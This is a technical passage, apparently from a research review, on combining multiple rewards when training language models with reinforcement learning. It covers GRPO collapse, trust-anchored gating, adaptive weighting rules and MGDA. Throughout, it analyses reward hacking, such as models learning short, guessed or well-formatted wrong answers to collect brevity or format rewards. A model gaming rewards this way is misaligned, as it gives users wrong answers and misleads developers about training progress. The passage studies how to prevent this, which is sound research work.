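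Li and colleagues computed the path from a policy that chooses the null action 50% of the time, the easy one 5% and the useful one 45%. The useful action grew at first and the true reward rose with it. The easy action then took over, reaching 99% after about 10,000 updates, and the true reward fell towards 0.19. The covariance law predicts this reversal. When the null action is gone and the easy action has probability $p$, the covariance between the primary reward and the sum is

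$$p(1-p)\,(0.10 - 0.91)\,(1.10 - 1.01) \approx -0.07\,p(1-p),$$

so correctness must fall.

The proof makes the strong assumptions that rewards are binary, every action has its own logit (a tabular policy), each update equals its average over all possible samples, and training uses no clipping or KL penalty. The theorem also describes an end state that training may not reach, since one example in the paper takes a million updates.

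The proof does not cover MO-GRPO, which can give different advantages to two responses that each earn one reward. In numerical runs from the same starting policy, MO-GRPO also ended at the easy action with $\eta = 0.1$ but kept the useful one with $\eta = 0.2$.

### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

Li and colleagues' remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), puts one reward first, which they call the anchor. If $r_1$ is the anchor, a response's combined reward is

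$$r_1 \cdot \frac{1 + \sum_{k>1} \lambda_k r_k}{1 + \sum_{k>1} \lambda_k}, \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0.$$

When correctness is the anchor and brevity has weight $\lambda = 1$, a wrong answer scores 0, a long correct answer 0.5 and a short correct answer 1. In the worked example, the easy action now earns 0.10 on average and the useful one earns $0.1 \times 1 + 0.81 \times 0.5 = 0.505$. A wrong answer always gets the lowest possible reward, so its advantage is never positive. Li and colleagues prove that the averaged dynamics then lead to the useful action for any positive $\lambda$, if the anchor is the primary reward, $\rho > 0$ and $\eta < 1$.

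The gate is not new. For $\lambda = 1$, it is exactly half the sum of correctness and the conditional length reward that Liu and colleagues used, and GRPO's normalisation removes the factor of one half. Li and colleagues add the convergence proof and a procedure for choosing the anchor.

### Experiments on language models

In the main experiments, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B for 500 steps on mathematics and programming, with correctness as the primary reward. In mathematics, the auxiliary reward was for either responses under 200 tokens or negative final answers. In programming, it was for programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds or in under 3 milliseconds. No correct program ran in under 3 milliseconds. Only the 200-token and 60-millisecond rewards are sound in this section's sense, because the other two are deliberate loopholes.

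The table gives pass@4, the chance that at least one of four sampled answers is correct:

| Model and auxiliary reward | Before training | Correctness only | Plain sum | MO-GRPO | TAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, under 200 tokens | 0.140 | 0.481 | 0.138 | 0.151 | 0.453 |
| 4B, under 200 tokens | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.220 | 0.217 | 0.581 |
| 1.7B, negative answer | 0.140 | 0.481 | 0.026 | 0.033 | 0.494 |
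| 4B, negative answer | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.041 | 0.021 | 0.632 |
| 1.7B, under 60 ms | 0.176 | 0.325 | 0.096 | 0.148 | 0.355 |
| 4B, under 60 ms | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.350 | 0.372 | 0.595 |
| 1.7B, under 3 ms | 0.176 | 0.325 | 0.000 | 0.016 | 0.335 |
| 4B, under 3 ms | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.108 | 0.123 | 0.585 |

When the rewards included brevity, training on their plain sum shortened Qwen3-4B's responses to nine tokens, just enough for a guessed answer in the required template. Responses averaged 175 tokens after training with TAG and 310 after training on correctness alone.

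Several other baselines did no better on the mathematics tasks. Neither dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation nor using PG-OT, which scores each response by its distance from the Pareto front of its group, prevented the collapse. Taking the minimum of the two rewards failed in three of the four mathematics settings and learned only partially in the fourth. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 didn't prevent the collapse, and a coefficient of 1 prevented most learning.

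Li and colleagues also adapted Moskovitz and colleagues' constrained method, requiring the auxiliary reward to average at least 0.5. Unlike the original, their version kept the weight on that reward from going negative. The weight fell to zero within about 20 steps of the reward reaching that target, so training continued on correctness alone, yet accuracy didn't recover. A policy that writes only nine-token guesses probably samples too few worked solutions to learn from.

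Results on other models were more mixed. With the negative-answer reward, the plain sum cut Llama-3.2-3B's pass@4 to 0.081 and Llama-3.1-8B's to 0.075, while TAG kept both near 0.94. But with a brevity reward, the 8B model trained on the plain sum learned to reason within the limit, and its accuracy stayed between 0.55 and 0.62, close to TAG's 0.63. On Qwen3-30B-A3B with the brevity reward, accuracy was 0.58 for the plain sum, 0.66 for TAG and 0.71 for training on correctness alone.

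Training does not always collapse when the auxiliary reward is sound. Whether it does probably depends on how many correct answers already satisfy that reward. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, most answers to the easier problems were already within 4,000 tokens, and GRPO lost some accuracy but did not collapse.

TAG also has a drawback. With it, 39% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses were both short and wrong, even though the gate gives such responses no reward. Learning to be brief on some problems seems to have made the model brief on others that needed more steps.

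### Is this just misweighting?

An obvious objection is that the developer chose the wrong weights. Somebody who values correctness nine times as much as brevity should not weight them equally. In the two-action model, this objection is largely right. With weights $w_P$ on the primary reward and $w_A$ on the auxiliary one, the useful action has the higher expected score whenever

$$w_A < \rho\, w_P.$$

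Equal weights cannot satisfy this condition if $\rho$ is below 1, but weights of 0.9 and 0.1 satisfy it easily when $\rho$ is 0.9. Exact policy gradient then selects the useful action, as does GRPO without the division by the standard deviation.

Standard GRPO behaves differently, because dividing by the standard deviation can erase the weights. Suppose all eight responses to a hard problem are wrong and two of them are short. If brevity has a weight of 0.1, the rewards are 0.1 for the short responses and 0 for the rest, and the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58. A weight of 1 or 0.001 gives the same advantages. Li and colleagues calculate that, with $\eta = 0$ and $\rho$ at or below 0.2, the policy ends up favouring the easy action for every ratio of weights down to 1 in 1,000, even if it starts with 85% probability on the useful one.

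The experiments allow a more direct test. If the problem were only misweighting, a policy trained on a 0.9 to 0.1 sum should score well on that sum. The accuracy and brevity rates that Li and colleagues report for Qwen3-4B give these scores:

| Training reward | Correct | Short | Plain sum | 0.9 to 0.1 sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.207 | 1.000 | 1.21 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 to 0.1 sum | 0.200 | 1.000 | 1.20 | 0.28 |
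| Correctness only | 0.503 | 0.199 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| TAG | 0.438 | 0.705 | 1.14 | 0.46 |

The policy trained on the plain sum scores highest on that sum, so optimisation worked there and misweighting is a fair description of the problem. But the policy trained on the 0.9 to 0.1 sum scores lowest on that sum, and training on correctness alone would have produced a much higher score. This is a failure of optimisation that misweighting does not explain.

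The sum weighted 0.9 to 0.1 avoided collapse in only one of the four mathematics settings, Qwen3-4B with the negative-answer reward. On Qwen3-1.7B with the same reward, Li and colleagues tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly 100% negative answers and an accuracy of 0.02 to 0.03, compared with 0.31 for TAG.

These results count against reweighting only under standard GRPO. Li and colleagues tested GRPO without the division only with equal weights, and they did not test GDPO, which preserves its weights by applying them after normalising. Either method might have worked without a gate if the auxiliary reward had a small weight.

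### Choosing which reward to put first

TAG chooses its anchor by training a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps. It then measures how far each copy has moved from the original, using the KL divergence per generated token on the copy's own responses, and selects the reward whose copy moved least. The reasoning is that exploiting a loophole requires responses that the original model would almost never write. This test selected correctness in every setting tried, and the copies trained on auxiliary rewards moved 2.8 to 23 times as far per token as the copy trained on correctness.

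The result depends on dividing the divergence by response length. With Qwen3-1.7B and the brevity reward, the divergence was 3.47 per token for the brevity copy and 0.29 for the correctness copy. If the brevity copy's responses were nine tokens long, their total divergence was about 31. The correctness copy would exceed that total with responses longer than 108 tokens. Li and colleagues say that a correctness copy's responses remain hundreds of tokens long, so total divergence would probably have selected brevity.

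A reward may also barely move the model without being important. A reward for writing in English would hardly change a model that already writes in English, so it would become the anchor. Nearly every response would then pass the gate, and correctness and brevity would be added together as before. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with the true reward. A developer who knows that correctness comes first can choose it as the anchor.

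Li and colleagues leave the harder case, where no objective deserves priority, to future work. In the locked door example, with helpfulness as the anchor and $\lambda = 1$, complying scores 0.5 and refusing scores 0. With safety as the anchor, the scores are reversed. The locksmith response scores 1 either way, but if the policy never samples it, the choice of anchor determines whether the model complies or refuses. Using the drift measurement to choose the anchor would favour whatever the original model already tended to do.

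Gating also requires a definition of failure. The zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so multiplying a score by another reward has no fixed interpretation. The developer would have to set a threshold for what counts as safe or helpful enough.

If a point on each objective is worth the same, the plain sum is the true reward, and it is correct to prefer the easy action, which totals 1.10, to the useful one, which totals 1.01. A developer may instead want neither objective to end up low. A policy that maximises the smaller of the two average rewards would take the easy action 47% of the time and the useful one 53%, averaging 0.53 on each objective. A mathematics assistant with this policy would answer almost half of all questions with a guess.

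## Do adaptive weights respond to real progress?

A fixed weight on brevity keeps rewarding short answers even when every answer is already short and most are wrong. Adaptive weighting changes the weights during training, often to favour whichever objective is lagging. Any such rule needs a measure of progress on each objective, which for a language model is normally the proxy reward.

### Rules from multi-task learning

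Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, derive weights from a model of noise. Suppose each label equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma_i^2$. For two tasks with squared-error losses $L_1$ and $L_2$, training then minimises

$$\frac{L_1}{2\sigma_1^2} + \frac{L_2}{2\sigma_2^2} + \log \sigma_1 + \log \sigma_2$$

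over the network's parameters and the two noise levels. The logarithms stop training from shrinking the total simply by raising $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma_i$ to zero gives $\sigma_i^2 = L_i$, so the weight on task $i$ is $1/(2L_i)$. Losses of 4 and 1 get weights of 0.125 and 0.5. This method, called uncertainty weighting, therefore favours the task with the smaller loss.

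GradNorm, from Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, tries to make all tasks learn at the same pace. It uses the length $G_i$ of each task's weighted gradient and the fraction of the task's initial loss that remains, $L_i(t)/L_i(0)$. Dividing that fraction by its average over tasks gives $r_i$, which is above 1 for a slow task. The weights then move so that each gradient length approaches a target:

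$$G_i \;\to\; \bar G\, r_i^{\alpha},$$

where $\bar G$ is the average length and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the method corrects the pace. If one loss has fallen to 20% of its initial value and another to 60%, then $r$ is 0.5 and 1.5. With $\alpha = 1$, the slower task's gradient should be three times as long. Computing the lengths for only the last shared layer kept the extra training time to about 5% on one vision dataset.

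Dynamic weight averaging uses losses alone, so it needs no separate gradients. With $m$ tasks, the weights are

$$w_i = m\, \frac{e^{\rho_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\rho_j/\tau}}, \qquad \rho_i = \frac{L_i(t-1)}{L_i(t-2)},$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature, often 2. If one loss has just halved and another has fallen by 10%, their shares are 45% and 55%.

GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) aims to minimise the worst loss. After each step it multiplies every weight by an exponential of the current loss and rescales the weights to add up to one:

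$$w_i \;\leftarrow\; \frac{w_i\, e^{\eta L_i}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{\eta L_j}}.$$

The losses originally came from different groups of data, but they can also come from separate objectives. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts by how often the model solves them and gives persistently hard prompts more weight, which improved pass@8 over GRPO by up to 13%.

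### When a falling loss means progress

These rules assume that a lower loss means the network has improved at its task, which is reasonable in supervised learning. If a network's depth estimates get closer to measured depths, for example, it has become better at estimating depth, at least on the training images. A developer can check the improvement on labelled images held back from training. The labels don't depend on the network, so it can lower the loss only by matching them.

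The training loss can still be misleading, because it may keep falling while the network memorises its training examples and gets worse on new ones. Held-out losses reveal this, so a weighting rule that uses them is safer.

Noisy labels cause a less obvious failure. Suppose two losses start at 1, but the first can fall to 0.1 and the second only to 0.6, because its labels contain errors. When both losses reach these minimums, GradNorm's target gradient norm with $\alpha = 1$ is six times as large for the second task as for the first. The second task's true gradient is zero by then, so the extra weight only amplifies noise from sampling minibatches. Uncertainty weighting does better here because it gives the second task one sixth of the first task's weight. But it would do the same if the labels were perfect and the loss stayed high because the task was hard, when more weight might help. *Multi-Task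 Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020) describes this difference between the methods, noting that GradNorm balances the pace at which tasks learn and ignores each task's uncertainty.

Uncertainty weighting also becomes unstable as losses approach zero, because its weights can grow without limit. In small regression experiments, Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues found that training with it progressed quickly at first and then deteriorated. GradNorm avoids this by keeping the sum of the weights constant.

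### Rules for language model rewards

Researchers have adapted both ideas to rewards. In an early example, Min, Perez-Rosas and colleagues used bandit algorithms to adjust several text-quality rewards during training (*Dynamic Reward Adjustment in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Counselor Reflection Generation*). Bandit algorithms learn by trial and error which option works best.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *DRBO*, propose two rules. Let $M_i(t)$ be the average of reward $i$ since training began, after putting all rewards on a common scale, and let $W_i$ be the importance that the developer assigns to it. The inverse rule favours low rewards and the delta rule favours rising ones:

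$$w_i \propto \frac{W_i}{M_i(t) + 1 + b_i}, \qquad\quad w_i \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{W_i\,\big(M_i(t) - M_i(t-1) + b_i\big)}{\tau}\right).$$

The algorithm also draws one objective at each step, with probability given by the weights. An objective drawn $n_i$ times in $t$ steps gets a bonus $b_i = \sqrt{2 \ln t / n_i}$, which is larger for objectives drawn less often. The inverse rule has this bonus in the denominator, so it lowers the weight of neglected objectives, although Chen, Gao and colleagues say that it encourages exploration of them.

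In the delta rule, the bonus can outweigh the progress it is supposed to supplement. At step 100, a reward one standard deviation above its running average changes that average by 0.01, while the bonuses for an objective drawn 30 times and one drawn 36 times differ by about 0.05.

On a shopping benchmark with eight kinds of task, the inverse rule beat equal weights by 0.6 to 5.7 points on all three models tested, while the delta rule beat equal weights on one.

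*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* uses per-objective gradients. If a step follows $\sum_i w_i \nabla J_i$, the plain sum of the rewards rises in proportion to $\sum_i w_i I_i$, where

$$I_i = \Big\langle \nabla J_i,\; \sum_k \nabla J_k \Big\rangle.$$

Maximising that rise while penalising distance from the old weights gives an exponential update, with a penalty of strength $\mu$ and a step size $\eta$:

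$$w_i \;\leftarrow\; \frac{w_i\, e^{\eta I_i/\mu}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{\eta I_j/\mu}}.$$

For gradients of (2, 0) and (−1, 1), the sum is (1, 1), so $I_1 = 2$ and $I_2 = 0$. With $\eta/\mu = 0.1$, as in the experiments, equal weights become 0.55 and 0.45. MGDA would favour the second objective, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. The results differ because the paper's rule is designed to raise the sum of the rewards as fast as possible, even if one reward gains nothing. The rule therefore assumes that a point on each reward is worth the same, although the paper presents it as a method for cases where no human preferences are available.

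$I_i$ is also the rate at which reward $i$ rises when the model follows the plain sum, so this is another rule that favours rising rewards. An objective with a noisy gradient gains weight too, because $I_i$ includes the squared length of the estimated gradient.

AMRP (adaptive multi-reward projection), from Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, uses three signals. For each reward it tracks a running mean $\mu_i$, a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and the latest change in the mean, $\Delta_i$. The weight is proportional to the product

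$$\underbrace{\mathrm{sp}\big(k_s(\bar\mu - \mu_i)\big)}_{\text{shortfall}} \;\times\; \underbrace{\Big(1 + \lambda \frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i + \epsilon}\Big)}_{\text{volatility}} \;\times\; \underbrace{\mathrm{sp}\big(-k_p \Delta_i\big)}_{\text{lack of progress}}, \qquad \mathrm{sp}(z) = \log(1 + e^z),$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $k_s$, $k_p$ and $\lambda$ control the strength of the signals. A reward therefore gains weight if it is low, variable or stagnant. These signals overlap. If a reward is 0 or 1 and a fraction $p$ of responses earn it, $\sigma_i/\mu_i = \sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is large whenever the reward is low.

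### How a gamed proxy misleads the weights

Suppose two proxy rewards, A and B, range from 0 to 1. A rises from 0.3 to 0.9, mostly because the policy has learned to exploit it, while the true value of the objective it is meant to measure rises only from 0.3 to 0.35. B accurately measures its objective and rises from 0.3 to 0.5.

If each reward is weighted by its remaining shortfall, the measured shortfalls of 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B give A $0.1/0.6 = 17\%$ of the weight. A's true shortfall is 0.65, which would give it 57%. If each reward is weighted by its recent gain instead, the measured gains of 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B give A 75%. A's true gain is 0.05, which would give it 20%.

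The same errors occur with the published rules, to different degrees. To apply uncertainty weighting and dynamic weight averaging, we define each loss as one minus the reward. For AMRP, we assume that each response scores 0 or 1 and that both rewards have stopped changing.

| Rule | A's share from the proxies | A's share from true values |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining shortfall | 17% | 57% |
| Recent gain | 75% | 20% |
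| AMRP, default settings | 14% | 67% |
| Dynamic weight averaging, $\tau = 2$ | 43% | 53% |
| Uncertainty weighting | 83% | 43% |

GradNorm with $\alpha = 1$ matches the first row because both losses started at the same value and its target gradient lengths are proportional to the current losses.

Weighting by recent gain increases the reward for the exploit as the policy uses it more, so the weights and the exploit can reinforce each other. Weighting by shortfall reduces the weight on the exploited proxy, which accidentally limits the damage but also hides that A's true objective has hardly improved.

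Shortfall rules can still encourage gaming before an exploit is common. If honest responses can earn at most 0.6 on a proxy and the target is higher, the rule will keep that reward's weight high however well the model does. The policy can reach the target only by exploiting the proxy.

### AMRP and the problem with averages

Yuan and colleagues developed AMRP for the problem described in the previous section, where rewards that are sound individually lead to bad results when added. They trained models on mathematics with rewards for a correct answer, for putting the whole response inside the required tags, and for length. The length reward is full up to 2,800 tokens, then falls to zero at 3,000.

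With equal fixed weights, the summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between steps 35 and 40, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The policy had started to write short, well-formatted wrong answers. If the other two rewards were equal at step 40 and the running means had reached their step-40 values, AMRP's shortfall and volatility terms would give accuracy about 96% of the weight.

After training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had the following average scores on three mathematics benchmarks:

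| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal fixed weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| DRBO, inverse | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 79.2 |
| DRBO, delta | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

AMRP has the highest accuracy but the lowest mean of any trained model. The mean weights format and accuracy equally, so it favours training with equal fixed weights, which maximises the same sum. A model that lost 18 points of accuracy still counts as a clear success by this measure.

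AMRP beats equal fixed weights on a weighted average only if accuracy counts for more than 51% of the total, and beats DRBO's delta rule only if accuracy counts for more than 73%. Most users of a mathematics assistant would probably accept such weights. Judging balance by the lowest of the three scores also favours AMRP (60.7, against 37.5 for fixed weights). But each of these measures depends on a judgement about what matters. Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues similarly observed, for vision tasks, that no single number measures multi-task performance meaningfully in every case.

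Yuan and colleagues emphasise accuracy for mathematics, where AMRP has a low overall mean. For answering questions with citations, they emphasise the overall mean, and AMRP does well on both measures. Its mean of correctness and citation quality on that task was 59.1 on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, compared with 51.0 for equal weights, and 75.6 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 59.2.

The gain in mathematics is probably real but smaller than the table shows. Each result comes from a single run. One of the three benchmarks has only 30 distinct problems, and repeating each one 32 times adds little information because the model uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. In tests of other AMRP settings, average accuracy ranged from 54.5 to 59.1, with a mean of about 57.4. The default settings gave the best result. AMRP therefore seems to prevent a large loss of accuracy and to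 improve formatting, but to make the model little more accurate than it was before training.

Equal weights also did much better with GDPO, which normalises each reward separately. Accuracy was 52.5 with equal weights and 57.2 with AMRP, so most of the original collapse came from how GRPO handles the summed reward. Yuan and colleagues do not report a model trained on accuracy alone, or one with a fixed weight as high as AMRP would choose. The highest fixed share they tried for accuracy was 50%, which gave an accuracy of 45.9, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from changing the weights and how much from putting nearly all the weight on accuracy.

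### Testing dynamic reward weighting

The dynamic reward weighting experiments trained Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, split into training, validation and test problems. The accuracy reward required an exact match with the reference answer. The conciseness reward compared a response's length with the average so far, and the clarity reward checked for words such as "first" and "second".

The paper tests two methods. One leaves the weights alone and multiplies every reward by

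$$0.5 + 1.5 \tanh(\Delta \mathrm{HV}),$$

where $\Delta\mathrm{HV}$ measures how far the latest checkpoint extends the Pareto front of earlier checkpoints on the validation problems. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation should cancel this factor almost entirely. Yet the GRPO results with this method differed from the baselines by up to 0.018 in accuracy and 82 tokens in length, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. Those differences are a rough guide to how much results vary between runs.

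The other method is the gradient-based rule. The table gives accuracy, response length in tokens and clarity, averaged over the Pareto front of each run's checkpoints. The last column comes from the baselines for the first method, which also used equal fixed weights but had a constant learning rate and ordinary clipping:

| Algorithm | Gradient-based weights | Equal weights, same settings | Equal weights, other settings |
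|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.836 / 650 / 0.980 | 0.830 / 861 / 0.960 | 0.832 / 687 / 0.935 |
| REINFORCE | 0.802 / 1202 / 0.868 | 0.760 / 1336 / 0.850 | 0.798 / 872 / 0.994 |
| RLOO | 0.820 / 701 / 0.980 | 0.820 / 847 / 0.937 | 0.820 / 720 / 0.940 |

(REINFORCE and RLOO are simpler policy-gradient algorithms that do not divide by the group's standard deviation.)

With matched settings, the gradient-based rule does at least as well as equal weights on every measure. But with GRPO and RLOO, most of the reduction in length comes from changing the settings. With REINFORCE, equal weights under the other settings give much shorter and clearer responses at nearly the same accuracy, although the researchers chose the fastest-converging of three runs there. The adaptive weights may still help, particularly with clarity, but their effect is no larger than that of a learning-rate schedule and clipping.

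The method also takes more compute. Even with gradients from only 16 middle layers, a run took 24 hours on eight H200 GPUs, compared with 14 hours for the first method. On average, the method reached its Pareto front about six training steps sooner than the baselines, out of roughly 70.

The weight on conciseness quickly fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy. This was sensible because conciseness is easy to learn. However, the method was less effective on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, whose accuracy fell as their responses got shorter. Those models face a real trade-off between the rewards, and learning the most responsive rewards faster does not resolve it. The paper proves that the ratio between any two weights stays bounded if the step sizes have a finite sum. This rules out extreme weights but does not show that the weights track progress.

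### What would tie the weights to real progress?

More accurate measurement does not by itself fix an adaptive rule. Suppose the developer learns that A's true value is only 0.35 and uses this number in the shortfall rule. A's weight rises to 57%, but that weight still multiplies the gamed proxy, so training exploits the proxy's flaw more. Weighting by true gain works better here because it gives A a weight of only 20%.

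The gain in an objective's true value is a poor guide to its weight when the objective is hard. Correctness may stay flat for many steps because the policy rarely samples a correct answer, and reducing its weight would slow learning further. Comparing the proxy with the true value helps distinguish a hard objective from a gamed proxy. If both are flat, the objective is hard, and more weight or more varied samples may help. If the proxy rises and the true value doesn't, the proxy is being gamed, and the developer should lower its weight or repair it.

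Held-out human judgement is the most direct source of such comparisons. A check with 500 judgements can detect a win rate of about 55%, and checking five objectives this way at 20 checkpoints would take 50,000 judgements. Some developers could afford this, but the weights could change only 20 times in a run, whereas AMRP updated its weights at every step in the mathematics experiments. Annotators may also share the reward model's biases.

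Separate automatic evaluators are cheaper and can score every checkpoint, but they help only to the extent that their errors differ from the reward model's. In the example, an evaluator that misses half of A's inflation would give A a score of 0.625. Weighting by recent gain would then give A 62%, which is better than 75% but far from 20%. An evaluator from a different model family, trained on different preference data, is more likely to detect the exploit. Once its scores control the weights, its errors also affect training, so the developer needs another evaluator for the final test.

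As in constrained training, the developer can set a threshold and stop rewarding a proxy once its average reaches the level beyond which it no longer tracks the true objective. If raising A above 0.5 earned no more reward, training would not push it to 0.9. The threshold requires almost no extra computation, but finding that level still requires some measure of true value.

A threshold also cannot stop gaming below it. If A's true value rises steadily with its proxy, the true value will be only about 0.32 when the proxy reaches 0.5. Yuan and colleagues' length reward already had a threshold, since a 50-token answer earned no more than a 2,800-token one. Responses still became much shorter when the weights were fixed, because short wrong answers reliably earned both the format and length rewards.

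None of the three sets of language model experiments directly tests whether adaptive weights amplify a learned reward that the model is gaming. Dynamic reward weighting used only rules that a program can check, and it used the same word search to train for clarity and to evaluate it. Chen, Gao and colleagues looked for reward hacking in a few example responses. In one example, the task was to identify the intended audience in a search for men's shirts. The model trained with equal weights answered "1", and the one trained with DRBO's inverse rule answered "men". This shows that the metric was right about that example, but it doesn't rule out gaming elsewhere.

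AMRP comes closest to testing this, because one experiment used learned scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. AMRP improved the overall score by about half a point over equal weights on both models. But the same reward model provided the training rewards and the final scores, so a policy that exploited it would also have scored well. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that AMRP "does not validate the rewards themselves". A direct test could use Gao and colleagues' design, which uses a larger gold model in place of human judgement. Researchers would build a known flaw into one of several proxies, train some policies with fixed weights and others with adaptive weights, and compare their gold scores at the same distance from the initial policy.

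## What happens when the set of objectives changes during development?

Adaptive weighting changes how much each objective counts but leaves the list of objectives alone. Developers also change the list, in four ways:

- They add an objective, for instance by starting to reward the model for admitting uncertainty.
- They remove one, such as a house style.
- They redefine one. "Safe" might once have meant refusing every question about medicines, and now mean answering with the right warnings.
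- They measure one differently, by scoring the same quality with a new reward model.

Replacing the reward model for a quality and redefining the quality itself both swap one scoring function for another, so training software handles them the same way. But if an old and a new reward model for the same quality disagree about a response, at least one of them is wrong, whereas after a redefinition both can be right because they measure different things.

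### Weights are exchange rates

If rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ have weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, losing one point of $r_1$ and gaining $w_1/w_2$ points of $r_2$ leaves the weighted sum unchanged. The weights therefore set an exchange rate between points of each reward, and a new reward model can change how much quality a point represents.

Suppose response A scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and response B scores 0 for helpfulness and 1.5 for safety. With equal weights of 0.5, the totals are 0.5 and 0.75, so training favours B. The developer then hires more careful annotators and retrains the helpfulness model. If the old annotators found A more helpful 73% of the time and the new ones do 88% of the time, A's helpfulness lead under the Bradley–Terry model grows from one point to two. A's total rises to 1, and training now favours A. The responses and the developer's priorities haven't changed,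 but the helpfulness scores have twice the spread, which doubles their influence at the same weight.

The KL coefficient $\beta$ is also an exchange rate, between reward and divergence from the reference model. Doubling the spread of every reward at the same $\beta$ has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so the policy can move further from the reference model.

MGDA has no fixed weights to go out of date, but it also depends on the units of the losses, with the opposite effect. For gradients of (2, 0) and (−1, 1), its step lowers both losses at a rate of 0.4. If the first loss doubles in scale, its gradient becomes (4, 0), and MGDA steps against (0.15, 0.77). Both losses now fall at a rate of 0.62, but in its original units the first loss falls at only 0.31, half as fast as the second.

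A developer can correct for a change of unit by scoring a fixed set of responses with the old and new reward models. If the standard deviation of the scores has doubled, halving the weight restores the old trade-off between objectives. This works only if the two sets of scores are highly correlated. Otherwise, the new model also ranks responses differently, and rescaling the weight can't restore the old trade-off.

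Normalising each reward within its group, as GDPO does, makes the correction automatic. The exchange rate between objectives is then measured in standard deviations of the current policy's scores, so it drifts as the policy changes.

Rescaling a score leaves the same solutions Pareto optimal, because it only stretches one axis of the front. A theorem about reaching the front therefore still applies after rescaling, although training may end at a very different point on the front.

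### MGDA and the added objective

Suppose MGDA has converged on $m$ objectives, so that some weights give $\sum_{i=1}^m \lambda_i g_i = 0$. The developer adds an objective with gradient $g_{m+1}$. Keep the old weights and give the new objective a weight of zero:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i g_i + 0 \cdot g_{m+1} = 0.$$

These weights are non-negative and add up to one, so MGDA can choose them. No vector is shorter than the zero vector, so the shortest weighted average is still zero and MGDA takes no step. This follows from the definition of Pareto stationarity, so it holds for any network and any new objective.

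The new objective need not even conflict with the old ones. Take a model with two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and the losses

$$f_1 = \tfrac12 (x-1)^2, \qquad f_2 = \tfrac12 (x+1)^2, \qquad f_3 = \tfrac12 (y-5)^2.$$

Training on $f_1$ and $f_2$ has stopped at (0, 0), where their gradients are (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The developer then adds $f_3$, whose gradient there is (0, −5). Raising $y$ to 5 would cut $f_3$ from 12.5 to zero and leave the other two losses unchanged. MGDA still stays at (0, 0), because it moves only when it can improve every objective, and no step improves both $f_1$ and $f_2$.

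With an equally weighted sum, by contrast, the old gradients cancel and only the new one remains, so training follows it to (0, 5). In general, if a weighted sum has converged and the old weights keep their proportions, the first step after adding an objective is steepest descent on the new loss. To first order, the old weighted total doesn't change, though one old objective may improve while another gets worse.

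PCGrad also updates the model in this example, because it cancels the two opposed gradients and keeps the third. CAGrad with $c$ below 1 updates it too, as it does when one objective's gradient is zero.

Restarting MGDA from an earlier checkpoint may help only a little. If it starts from (3, 0) with all three losses and takes small steps, it lowers $f_1$ and $f_3$ by equal amounts until $f_1$ reaches its minimum, then stops. By then $f_1$ has fallen from 2 to 0, but $f_3$ has fallen only from 12.5 to 10.5.

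Training seldom reaches an exact stationary point. If the shortest weighted average of the old gradients has length $\varepsilon$, adding another gradient cannot make it longer, so MGDA's vector has length at most $\varepsilon$. For example, if $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the new gradient has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others, MGDA gives it about 1% of the weight, and the new loss falls at a rate of about 0.01. Giving each of three losses a weight of 1/3 would lower the new loss at a rate of 0.33.

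Noise softens the result much more. Suppose the old gradients are opposites of length 1, the new gradient is perpendicular to them with the same length, and every estimate has independent noise of squared length $n$. If the noise vectors are perpendicular to one another and to the gradients, which is nearly true in many dimensions, the weight on the new objective is

$$\lambda_3 = \frac{n}{2 + 3n}.$$

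This is zero for exact gradients, 4% for $n = 0.1$ and 25% for $n = 2$. With gradients as noisy as those of language models, MGDA would probably improve a new objective at a reasonable pace, but only because the noise masks that training has converged on the old ones.

### Taking an objective away

Training usually moves to a new point when the developer removes an objective. In the example, if the developer drops $f_2$ at (0, 0), nothing cancels the gradient of $f_1$ anymore, so training moves $x$ to 1 and $f_2$ rises from 0.5 to 2.

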